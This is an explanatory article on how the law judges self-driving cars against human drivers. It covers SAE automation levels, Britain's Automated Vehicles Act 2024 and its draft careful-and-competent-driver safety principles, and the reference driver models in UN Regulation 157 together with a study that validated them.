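# Self-driving cars and the human driver standard: what the law requires and what safety claims show

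## What a human-driver standard can mean for a self-driving car

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can steer, brake, accelerate and respond to traffic by itself, for all or part of a trip, with no human watching the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in several American cities in cars with nobody behind the wheel. Traffic codes, vehicle regulations and accident law developed around human drivers, and lawmakers, courts and regulators now have to decide how much of what they expect of a person they should also expect of a machine. One question is whether the car must meet the legal standard set for a human driver. Another is how much a company's claim that its car is autonomous, or that it crashes less often than people do, shows about how well the car drives.

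No single standard applies to self-driving cars. Three bodies of law apply to them. Traffic law covers whether someone broke a rule of the road, vehicle safety law covers whether the design is fit for the road, and liability law covers who pays for harm. Only parts of this law use a human driver as the standard.

### One red light, three legal questions

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a car driving itself through a city while its licensed driver sleeps in a reclined seat, as the manufacturer invited drivers to do in its advertising. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk, and the police arrest the sleeping driver.

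When a self-driving car runs a red light, the breach of traffic law is clear, but it is hard to identify the offender. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, regard the American position as unsettled. They would hold the computer to the standard of a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible for it. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, took a different approach in *Automated Vehicles* (2020), a consultation summary. They proposed that the person in the seat should be immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, and that a regulator should take up violations with the company behind the system.

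Vehicle safety law governs the design that every car in a fleet shares, rather than one car's behaviour at one junction. In Europe, as Koopman and Widen describe it, a design needs type approval, which means that independent testers examine it and a government certificate then permits its sale. American manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards and need no approval before release, though regulators audit them afterwards. The general American criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk, which makes no reference to a driver. The first global technical regulation on automated driving systems received formal approval in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026). Permission to sell a car does not settle questions of traffic law or driver liability, however. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission pointed out that the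 UN vehicle rules leave both to each country.

The pedestrian's family may recover money because someone failed to take reasonable care or because the product was defective, and courts handle those two claims quite differently. Under the British proposal, the insurer would pay the family without anyone having to prove fault.

### What an automation level records

Companies and journalists usually describe these cars by a number from 0 to 5. The numbers come from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, a document of the engineering body SAE International. The current edition is from 2026, but the fuller explanations below come from the 2021 edition.

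The scheme divides driving into three tasks that a person or the system must do: steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, and bringing the car to safety when the system fails or reaches its limits. It does not count choosing the destination as part of driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over after a failure | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
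| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Human and system share them | Human | Human | Yes |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Yes |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when alerted or when a fault is evident | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | System | None |

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task at Levels 3 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, so the human must supervise and remains the driver, even when they have little to do physically. A feature's operating limits, which engineers call its operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the manufacturer designs it for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature meant for freeway traffic jams and one meant for a single neighbourhood in good weather. Strictly,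 a level describes a feature, not a car, because one car may have several features and the driver may have none of them switched on.

The levels in the table do not measure driving skill. SAE International calls them "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal", and states in the 2026 edition that the document "is not a safety standard". The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. In the 2021 edition, SAE International explained that no test or set of tests could conclusively verify a level, and that poor performance does not automatically change one. A feature designed for Level 5 is still Level 5 after it encounters a road it cannot handle, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when it has a safety driver on board.

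The SAE automation levels do not rank systems by quality. SAE International rejected the idea that Level 4 is "better" than Level 2 or 3, noting that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been running at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 system that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to engineer. A level given without the system's operating limits therefore leaves out most of what one would want to know about the car's abilities.

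Waymo's robotaxis fit the Level 4 description because they operate in set areas and no passenger has to be ready to take over. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes some of their worse incidents. During Fourth of July celebrations in San Francisco, at least one reportedly drove over an exploding firework while carrying two passengers. In Austin, as many as five blocked police and emergency crews responding to a shooting. These anecdotes don't show how often the cars drive badly, but they do show that a car can qualify as Level 4 and still drive in a way that would get a human into trouble.

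Thairath Online's *Update on SAE Levels* (2026) puts version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software among the systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road. Even if a car of that kind covers forty miles of motorway without one harsh brake or late lane change, it is still at Level 2, and the person in the seat is still the driver. The smoothness may even be a hazard. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission noted research showing that people who monitor a machine but rarely have to intervene grow drowsy or over-confident. Some commentators expect safety to dip just where assistance starts to feel like self-driving.

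The SAE levels do not correspond exactly to legal categories either. In their joint final report of January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended a legal test for self-driving that requires the feature to drive safely and legally even if no individual is monitoring it. They observed that this test matches no SAE level. It is stricter than Level 3, where the human must notice evident faults such as a broken suspension, but it allows the car to ask a human to take over, and Level 4 does not rely on a human to do so.

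"Autonomous" is even vaguer. SAE International avoids the word because some people reserve it for Level 5, others use it for any level, and some American state laws apply it from about Level 3 upwards. A company that calls its car autonomous may be making a claim about who is driving, but not about how well the car drives.

### Four human drivers and a ball

Comparing a car with human drivers might show how well it drives, even if the label cannot, but someone has to choose which drivers to compare it with. People in the debate use at least four different kinds of driver as the standard.

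A car is moving along a residential street with a 30 mph limit and parked cars on both sides. A ball rolls out 20 metres ahead, and a child runs after it into the car's path. For this example, we assume that an alert driver needs one second to react to the ball and then brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second each second.

The average-driver benchmark is the crash rate of all human drivers combined. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission describe these drivers as ranging "from the safe to the distracted, drowsy, drunk, drugged or disqualified". When a child steps into the road, some drivers will already have slowed down, but one who is looking at a phone at 30 mph and takes two seconds to react can hit the child before braking. A fleet of self-driving cars can therefore match the benchmark while hitting some children whom a sober and attentive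 driver would have missed.

The careful and competent driver is someone the law would recognise as driving properly, and Britain has since written this standard into statute. This driver sees that the parked cars hide the pavement and slows to 20 mph before any ball appears. From that speed the car stops in about 15 metres, or 19 if a glance in the mirror delays braking by another half second.

An ideal driver who is never distracted sets an even higher standard for reaction time, but a benchmark based only on attention doesn't specify the approach speed. At 30 mph, the undistracted driver needs about 26 metres to stop and hits the child at roughly 21 mph. Anyone comparing a car with this driver should therefore check whether the imaginary human starts at the speed a prudent person would have chosen or at the speed the car was already doing.

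The last of the four is the driver who never causes a crash, where "causes" means "is to blame for". The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission describe the test as whether a human who drove the same way would be liable in negligence. A court might well find a human liable for driving at 30 mph past the parked cars, since the ball was a warning and the driver could have chosen a lower speed. If the child had run out without the ball or any other warning, the court may find no liability, in which case the car would pass the test even though it had hit a child.

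Engineers like the blame standard because they can turn parts of it into formulas. Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, has proposed a mathematical model of the duty of care, whose rules programmers can build into a car as a safety envelope. The Commissions welcomed the transparency of this approach but doubted that any set of formulas would capture every detail of context that affects whether people blame a driver.

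Counting only the crashes a self-driving car is to blame for also misses crashes that its driving helps cause. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake for no visible reason. The driver behind is legally at fault in every one of those crashes. Koopman and Widen would have companies beat the human figures for both at-fault crashes and all crashes. That seems right, because otherwise a company could improve its record by being at fault in fewer crashes, even if its cars were in just as many.

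### The same rules, the same care or the same results

Much of the confusion over "the same standard as a human driver" arises because the phrase can be read in three ways. It can mean that a self-driving car must obey the same rules, such as stopping at a red light. It can also mean that the car must take the same care, such as slowing for a hazard that no sign marks. Or it can mean that the car must have the same results, measured in crashes and injuries over many miles.

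Self-driving cars can be safer overall than human drivers and still break rules that human drivers must follow. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. A human driver would have to answer in court for each of those breaches. Courts judge the particular act in criminal and accident cases, and Koopman and Widen note that saving a thousand lives does not excuse a homicide.

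Another of their examples, based on a 2022 robotaxi crash in California, shows the difference between following traffic rules and driving carefully. The robotaxi was turning left at night across a multi-lane road. An oncoming car was speeding in a turn-only lane, and the robotaxi relied on it to slow and turn. The car did neither, the robotaxi made an emergency stop in its path, and the collision injured several people. The company argued that the injuries should not count against the robotaxi's record because the other driver was more at fault. The other driver may have broken more rules, but a careful person would still have waited a few seconds for the car to pass.

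There is a serious case for judging self-driving cars by results alone. Some respondents to the British consultation argued that cars only 5 to 10 per cent safer than human drivers would save lives from the first day and keep improving. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission partly accepted this argument in 2020, warning that a regulator who waits until the cars match the best human drivers in every situation might deprive the public of safer roads for years. One objection is that total deaths don't show who bears the remaining risk. If a technology saved a thousand car occupants but killed a hundred more pedestrians, total deaths would fall, but pedestrians could fairly object. Totals are also hard to compare because some roads are much more dangerous than others. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the most dangerous type of road has about five times the death rate per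 mile of the safest.

Regulators who want to test for care rather than totals usually still judge results, but one situation at a time. They use a reference driver model, which is a formula or simulation of how a specified human would react. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that the car should avoid a collision in every test scenario where a careful and competent human could avoid one. This is stricter than comparing averages, since a thousand uneventful miles elsewhere cannot make up for hitting a child the car should have avoided. But it still tests only for collisions, so the robotaxis that blocked the emergency crews in Austin could have passed. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) object that simulated testing centres on collision avoidance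 and lacks a way to judge driving behaviour as a whole.

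## Britain's careful and competent driver test

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, after a four-year review by the two Law Commissions. The Act lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a car to drive itself in Great Britain with nobody watching the road. The Act requires the minister to judge the car's safety against principles based on a careful and competent human driver.

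### Autonomy and quality as separate findings

Under section 1, a car passes the "self-driving test" if it is designed or adapted to travel autonomously using one of its features and can do so safely and legally.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels autonomously when equipment controls it instead of a person, and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. This definition is similar to an SAE level, since both depend on what the designer intended. It doesn't mention skill, so a car could meet it while driving terribly. The minister must therefore judge separately how well the car drives in particular places and circumstances, which the authorisation must specify. A car might pass on motorways and fail in city streets. Other sections of the Act restrict certain marketing terms to authorised cars.

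"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so neither word requires perfection. A traffic infraction is anything the car does in self-driving mode that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. Regulators must assume that nobody can prove anything about the imagined driver's state of mind, which excludes offences that require proof of intention. Careless driving is still included, and British law already defines it by comparison with a competent and careful driver. A car that squeezed past a cyclist could therefore commit an infraction even where no sign or road marking forbade the manoeuvre.

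Section 2 requires the minister to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with these cars than without them. A fleet can meet one aim without meeting the other. Cars slightly safer than the average driver would reduce casualties if they replaced ordinary cars mile for mile, but they would still be less safe than a careful and competent driver. A robotaxi could drive as well as a careful and competent human and still increase casualties, for example if its passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. Consultees told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that buses are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole.

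### Three candidates for the human driver

Before the Act, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission consulted on three possible safety standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Of 89 replies, 24 preferred the average-driver standard, 22 the competent and careful driver, and 5 the driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. The other 38, the largest group, proposed variations or something different.

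Mobileye called beating the average human driver a realistic goal. It roughly calculated from American statistics that a human driver has an accident about once every 50,000 hours. Cycling UK wanted cars that would never lose a point on a driving test. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, proposed comparing self-driving cars with a competent human driving a car with the most advanced driver assistance on sale. That standard would get harder to meet as the assistance improved. Transport for London thought all three standards were too low and wanted more attention to people outside cars. In London in 2019, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists suffered 3,147 deaths and serious injuries, compared with 575 among car occupants.

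The Commissions also saw a problem of blame in using the average driver as the standard. When a drunk driver kills someone, the courts treat the death as a crime. Between 2009 and 2018 they imprisoned 3,214 people in England and Wales for causing death or serious injury by driving. If a self-driving fleet only had to match the average driver, society would have to accept occasional collisions of this kind as part of self-driving, with no driver to punish.

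The Commissions considered acceptable risk a political question, so they did not choose between the three and recommended that a minister publish a standard. They insisted that the standard be measurable and include a comparison with the harm human drivers cause in Great Britain. Parliament then made the safety of a careful and competent driver the minimum and added the aim of improving overall road safety.

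### Ten principles and no target number

The Department for Transport published its draft statement of safety principles on 17 June 2026, in *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026). The department set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent human drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. Ten principles describe how a car that meets this standard should behave.

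Several of the principles cover driving that never leads to a collision. Principle 1 includes the Highway Code as well as traffic law, and the Code contains a lot of advice that a driver can ignore without automatically committing an offence. Under Principle 3, a car should predict hazards as well as react to them, so it should slow down beside parked cars as well as brake when a ball appears. Principle 5 concerns predictable behaviour and would count against a robotaxi that kept braking for no visible reason. Principle 8 concerns emergency services, so a car that blocked police on their way to a shooting would fall short even if it hit nothing.

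Under Principle 6, a car should improve road safety for everyone and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, so a company could not simply offset extra pedestrian deaths against lives saved inside cars. Principle 9 requires a car to recognise its operating limits and have a strategy for situations where it might exceed them.

The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Suppose careful drivers have one injury crash per million miles, and a trial fleet covers two million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have two crashes on average. A fleet twice as dangerous would average four, but about a quarter of the time it would have two or fewer by chance. Deaths are much rarer than injuries,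 so comparing death rates takes far more driving. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission cited a calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that it had 20 per cent fewer deaths than the American average.

The benchmark would also be uncertain. Risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems collecting collision data, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Even with a reliable benchmark, crash figures would become available only after the minister had decided to let the cars on the road.

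These are good reasons not to require a number before authorisation, but they do not justify having none afterwards. The Commissions accepted that regulators would struggle to measure safety before deployment. They expected the standard to matter most afterwards, when a regulator could suspend cars that consistently failed it. The Act requires the minister to monitor authorised cars and publish conclusions every year, but the draft contains no figure that would count as failure. The department believes that if cars behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This prediction is plausible, but only crash data can confirm it.

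### Giving the car a driving test

If the standard consists of behaviours, someone has to watch the car and judge how it drives, as driving examiners do with learners. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs Britain's driving tests, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle designs, to adapt the examiners' assessment framework to self-driving cars. Officials will first use the framework to consider applications for commercial pilots. According to the department's consultation, it should later support authorisation decisions.

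The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a lane on motorway-type roads. It defines the careful and competent driver as someone whose driving is good enough for admission to the national training programme for driving examiners. This definition is more specific than the one in the British draft and probably sets a higher standard.

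A short test works for people partly because examiners can assume so much about them. For example, a learner who stops for one pedestrian will almost certainly stop for the next, even if that person is dressed differently. Examiners have to establish this for software. The department asked for evidence on the safety principles in 2025, and its *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles - summary of responses and next steps* (2026) records some respondents' doubts about whether structured tests can reflect uncontrolled roads. Other respondents pointed out that a machine can take far more tests than a person, because developers can run it in simulation and it does not get tired. Both points seem right, and they suggest that a single drive with an examiner should be only a small part of the evidence.

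### Which human drivers a company may use

Principle 10 limits how companies may compare their cars with human drivers. The human data should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should adequately represent drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, pay attention and obey the traffic rules.

Road deaths in some American states are more than four times as high as in Great Britain, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission. A company's cars could have half the death rate of human drivers in one of those states and still have twice the British rate. The British rate also includes the drunk and distracted drivers whom Principle 10 excludes. Some of the gap between the countries will come from roads and vehicles, so the location matters as well as the driver. The consultation cites Waymo's American crash figures as evidence about average drivers, but cautions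 that other companies and British deployments may differ.

The comparison that Principle 10 requires will be difficult to produce. In 2022 the Commissions suggested one method, which starts with all human drivers and removes the deaths and injuries caused by those who were unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or over the alcohol limit. Police records can help identify those crashes, but the number of miles the same people drove is much harder to find. If an analyst removes their crashes but keeps their miles, the remaining drivers will look safer than they are, and the benchmark for self-driving cars will be too strict. Distraction is even harder to trace, because drivers who were looking at a phone have good reason not to mention it. One respondent to the call for evidence questioned whether anyone could identify careful and competent drivers for such a comparison.

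### What the public understood by the phrase

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) tested how people outside the industry understood "careful and competent". Researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and for residents of villages around Acle in rural Norfolk. Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers. Participants questioned an expert, sorted driving scenarios and discussed what evidence would convince them. They also completed surveys before and after the workshops.

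The share of respondents who considered the benchmark a reasonable way to judge a self-driving car rose from 38 per cent of 87 beforehand to 73 per cent of 84 afterwards, while the share who were unsure fell from 45 to 17 per cent. The sample was not representative of the country, and the organisers had shown participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving above the average driver, as a "golden standard". The rise therefore reflects how participants responded to that explanation and does not show what the public would think of the phrase on its own. Without the explanation, some participants took the phrase to describe an ordinary driver. One estimated that half of all drivers qualified, while others thought it should mean the top 5 per cent.

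The researchers concluded that the criteria should make clear that only the very best drivers meet the benchmark. The draft's Principle 10 describes a more ordinary driver who is sober and attentive and follows the rules. Some participants may therefore have endorsed a higher standard than the department later proposed.

Participants also applied the standard strictly. Given an account of a road incident, they rarely accepted mitigating circumstances and tended to think that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. They described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards or giving cyclists room, far more readily than in casualty figures. The department relied on this finding when it chose behaviours as the basis of the draft. Participants did not trust manufacturers to vouch for their own cars. Asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of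 the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world outcomes such as collisions and injuries.

### Is careful and competent too low?

Some respondents to the call for evidence argued that the standard implied acceptance of the present number of deaths and serious injuries, and that it was unambitious for machines that can detect more than people and do not get distracted. They also expected the public to forgive a machine less readily than a person. The point about present deaths is overstated, because today's total includes the victims of drunk, tired and distracted drivers, who fall short of the standard. But careful drivers also crash, and a car that can see in every direction at once could avoid some of those crashes.

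The department replied that a higher standard would slow down authorisation and so delay the safety benefits. This argument has some force, because people would have to rely on average drivers for longer, but it depends on the length of the delay, which the department did not estimate. Industry respondents added that nobody had defined a higher standard in measurable terms. This argument is weaker, because the call for evidence had produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. Parts of a higher standard might even be easier to measure. For example, some respondents to the call for evidence suggested that a car should react in less than 1.6 seconds, which they said courts consider a reasonable reaction time for a human driver.

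International alignment is probably the department's best argument. The UN regulation on automated driving systems uses nearly the same human benchmark, and manufacturers that have already gathered evidence for it will not want to gather different evidence for Britain. Ministers could still ask for more when they authorise a car, but some manufacturers might then launch in other countries first. One respondent also warned that very cautious cars could provoke the people behind them to drive aggressively.

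The minister can raise the standard later. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement, but a revised one takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects. During the Law Commissions' review, Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested starting at 5 per cent safer than human drivers and asking for another 5 per cent every other year. The draft has no such timetable, so any increase would depend on a future minister.

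### Who answers for the driving

Every authorised car must have a company responsible for ensuring that it continues to pass the self-driving test. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. It may be the manufacturer or a software developer, and it must have a good reputation and sound finances. If the car travels with nobody in a position to take control, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and detect and deal with problems. A robotaxi company could hold both roles.

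Other authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to take control but is not driving. As the Commissions recommended, this person will not be criminally liable for how the car drives itself.

The immunity has limits. It ends if the car asks the person to take over and they do not do so within the time allowed. It does not cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that the person chose to leave. It also does not protect someone who deliberately tampers with the equipment to use self-driving where the authorisation does not allow it. A person who takes back control is responsible for their own driving. If the car has left them in a dangerous position, the immunity can still cover a resulting offence, but only if their own conduct did not contribute to it by falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver, which is also the standard the law applies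 to the car.

British law expects a self-driving car to follow a human driver's rules, but when the car commits a traffic infraction, the company faces regulatory sanctions rather than prosecution in the user's place. The minister can order the company to prevent similar infractions, make it compensate road users who have lost out, or impose a financial penalty. One infraction also gives the minister grounds to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company avoids the orders and penalties if a failure by the licensed operator was the sole cause. The Act's criminal offences for companies mainly concern information, such as withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information about safety.

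### Since the consultation closed

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The next day ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which supports the draft and describes it as "a strong and sensible foundation".

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a robotaxi service in London will need separate consent as well as national authorisation, because it resembles a taxi service. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discussed the criteria for giving that consent, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and dealings with the emergency services. In YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners were uncomfortable with self-driving cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe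 as human-driven ones.

The minister cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved the statement of safety principles and it has taken effect. In June 2026 the department expected the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the full test will not apply to any car before then.

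## The UN rules and the attempt to put a careful driver into numbers

For a few situations on motorways, the UN vehicle rules describe much the same careful and competent driver as the British draft, but in seconds and metres rather than words. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for type approval of automated lane keeping systems. These systems work only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original regulation limited them to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The person in the driver's seat can stop watching the road but must take over when the system asks.

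The regulation forbids a system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To help decide which collisions are preventable, an annex sets out a simulation of a competent and careful human driver in three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the self-driving car should avoid it too. The regulation also defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle would pose.

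### A cut-in at 60 km/h

The annex offers two reference driver models. The simpler one waits for a fixed time and then brakes hard, and it never steers.

Suppose a car is driving itself at 60 km/h when a vehicle doing 30 km/h in the next lane starts to move into its lane ahead of it. The other vehicle keeps its speed, so the gap closes at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, until the automated car brakes.

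Vehicles always wander a little within their lanes. In the model, the driver therefore ignores the other vehicle until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking takes a further 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, which slows the car by 7.59 metres per second every second.

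| What the model driver does | Time | Closing speed at the end | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the risk | 0.4 s | 8.33 m/s | 3.3 m |
| Gets ready to brake | 0.75 s | 8.33 m/s | 6.3 m |
| Builds up to full braking | 0.6 s | 6.06 m/s | 4.5 m |
| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 0.8 s | 0 | 2.4 m |
| Total | 2.55 s | | 16.5 m |

The first two distances are the closing speed multiplied by the time. In the third row, the gap would shrink by 8.33 × 0.6 = 5.0 metres if the car did not brake. Because braking rises steadily from zero, the gap shrinks by 7.59 × 0.6² ÷ 6 = 0.46 metres less than that, and the closing speed falls by 7.59 × 0.6 ÷ 2 = 2.28 metres per second. Full braking then removes the remaining 6.06 metres per second over 6.06² ÷ (2 × 7.59) = 2.4 metres.

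To avoid a collision, the model driver therefore needs a gap of about 16.5 metres when the cut-in becomes perceptible. If the gap is 17 metres, a self-driving car that hits the other vehicle has failed to prevent a preventable collision. If the gap is 16 metres, the model driver would crash too, so the collision counts as unpreventable by human standards.

Two details of the model make little difference here. It allows slightly harder braking, 0.85 g, once the other vehicle is fully in front, which would shorten the gap by less than half a metre. The model driver also brakes only when the vehicles are within two seconds of colliding at their current speeds, which in this example means within 16.7 metres of each other.

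More than half of the 16.5 metres is used up before the brakes take effect. A machine with the same brakes that needed 0.2 seconds instead of 1.15 to start braking would need less than 9 metres. Under the regulation, automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that a human could not, and they must avoid any collision that they can safely avoid without causing another.

The model is only guidance, but the regulation also contains a binding formula for cut-ins. It applies when the other vehicle holds its lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The car must then avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, in seconds, is greater than the speed difference in metres per second divided by 12, plus 0.35. In the example, that threshold is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres.

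The formula measures the gap later than the model does, when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. If that vehicle is 1.8 metres wide, starts in a lane 3.5 metres wide and moves sideways at 1 metre per second, it takes about 0.8 seconds to get from the model's measuring point to the formula's. The gap shrinks by about 6.5 metres in that time, so the model driver's 16.5 metres becomes about 10 metres when measured at the formula's point. In this case, the binding rule requires slightly more of the car than the model driver could do.

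### The driver who brakes early

The annex's other model represents an anticipating driver, who starts to assess the risk as soon as the other vehicle moves sideways and brakes in proportion to the danger.

The model calculates how much room the driver would need to stop comfortably if the other vehicle suddenly braked as hard as it could. In the example, the car covers 12.5 metres during a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and another 34.7 metres while slowing comfortably at 4 metres per second each second. The model then subtracts the 5 metres the other vehicle would travel in an emergency stop and adds 4 metres for safety margins, giving a total of about 46 metres.

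The anticipating driver starts to slow down if the other vehicle is on course to move into the car's path at a gap shorter than that. The braking reaches the full comfortable rate at about 33 metres and becomes harder only below about 15 metres. At 30 metres, the anticipating driver is already braking at that comfortable rate, while the hard-braking driver does not brake. The regulation presents both as possible guides to what a competent and careful human would do.

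### Thirty-eight near-crashes

The regulation does not explain where the hard-braking model's values come from, although Japan's association of car manufacturers has published some background. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models against real people in dangerous cut-ins. They knew of no earlier study that had done so.

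Their recordings came from an American project in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove for two years with cameras and radar in their cars. A search found 685 cut-in events, 209 of which an earlier study had reviewed. The researchers kept 38 near-crashes after removing events such as those in traffic jams, those where the driver swerved instead of braking, and those where distraction played a part.

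For each near-crash, the researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements from the video. They then removed the human driver's braking and kept the car at constant speed until one of the models triggered braking. The other vehicle followed its original path. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

The hard-braking model crashed in three events in which the human drivers had avoided a crash. It braked in 34 of the 38 events, and in 27 of those it braked later than the human driver. The median delay was half a second, which in the cut-in at 60 km/h would shrink the gap by more than 4 metres. In all three crashes the other vehicle moved sideways quickly. The model ignores sideways speed, so it allows the same 1.15 seconds whether the other driver drifts across or swerves.

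The anticipating model did not crash, and it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier. In one case it braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away.

None of the humans crashed because the researchers used only near-crashes. Leaving out the crashes probably made little difference, since only 3 of the 685 original events were crashes. But the timing comparison may be slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers counted a human as reacting once the car was slowing by 0.2 metres per second each second, which a driver can achieve by easing off the accelerator.

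Two-thirds of the volunteer drivers in the 38 events were under 35, compared with about a third of American licence holders. Olleja and colleagues think these volunteers were more like average or even below-average drivers than competent and careful ones. In that case, a model of a careful driver should have braked earlier than they did, but the hard-braking model usually braked later. A regulator who relied on that model could approve a car that crashes in situations where ordinary drivers would not.

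An over-careful model may avoid a collision only because it braked for an earlier wobble that no sensible human would have reacted to. The regulator would then blame the car for failing to do the same. Such a model is less dangerous for people on the road than one that is not careful enough, but needless braking can still lead to rear-end crashes.

The study used 38 cut-ins on fairly straight American roads, so it cannot establish how well the models work elsewhere, and it did not test the regulation's other two situations. But it shows that two official versions of the same careful driver can brake more than a second apart. Olleja and colleagues recommended adding a measure of urgency, such as sideways speed, and testing any model against both crashes and near-crashes. They also suggested considering Waymo's driver model, which bases reaction time on how surprising an event is. The UN working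 party on automated vehicles adopted further amendments to Regulation 157 in September 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, these covered safety management and the use of the systems in several countries.

### From lane keeping to automated driving in general

Formulas for three motorway situations are little help with the cyclists, school buses and police cordons that a robotaxi can meet. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two much broader texts, UN Regulation 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both cover systems at Level 3 and above and leave driver assistance to other rules.

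The UN rules come in two texts because they fall under two treaties. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise one another's type approvals. The 1998 agreement also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States.

Neither text took effect everywhere on adoption. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month. For Regulation 185, that conflicts with the official notice the United Nations (2026) sent to the treaty's members on 30 July. The members have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation would then count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, so it cannot become binding before the end of January 2027. Individual countries can still opt out or delay.

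The Global Technical Regulation takes effect in a country only through national law. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, says in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that member countries are expected to start bringing all or part of such a regulation into their law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

Both texts keep the human benchmark. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) gives the draft's central principle that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. A car that matches that driver therefore still cannot pass if it creates an unreasonable danger of its own, such as a software fault that stops the whole fleet at once.

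The new rules differ from Regulation 157 mainly in how a manufacturer proves this. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the new rules rely less on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Most of the proof comes from a safety case, a safety management system and reports from use on the road.

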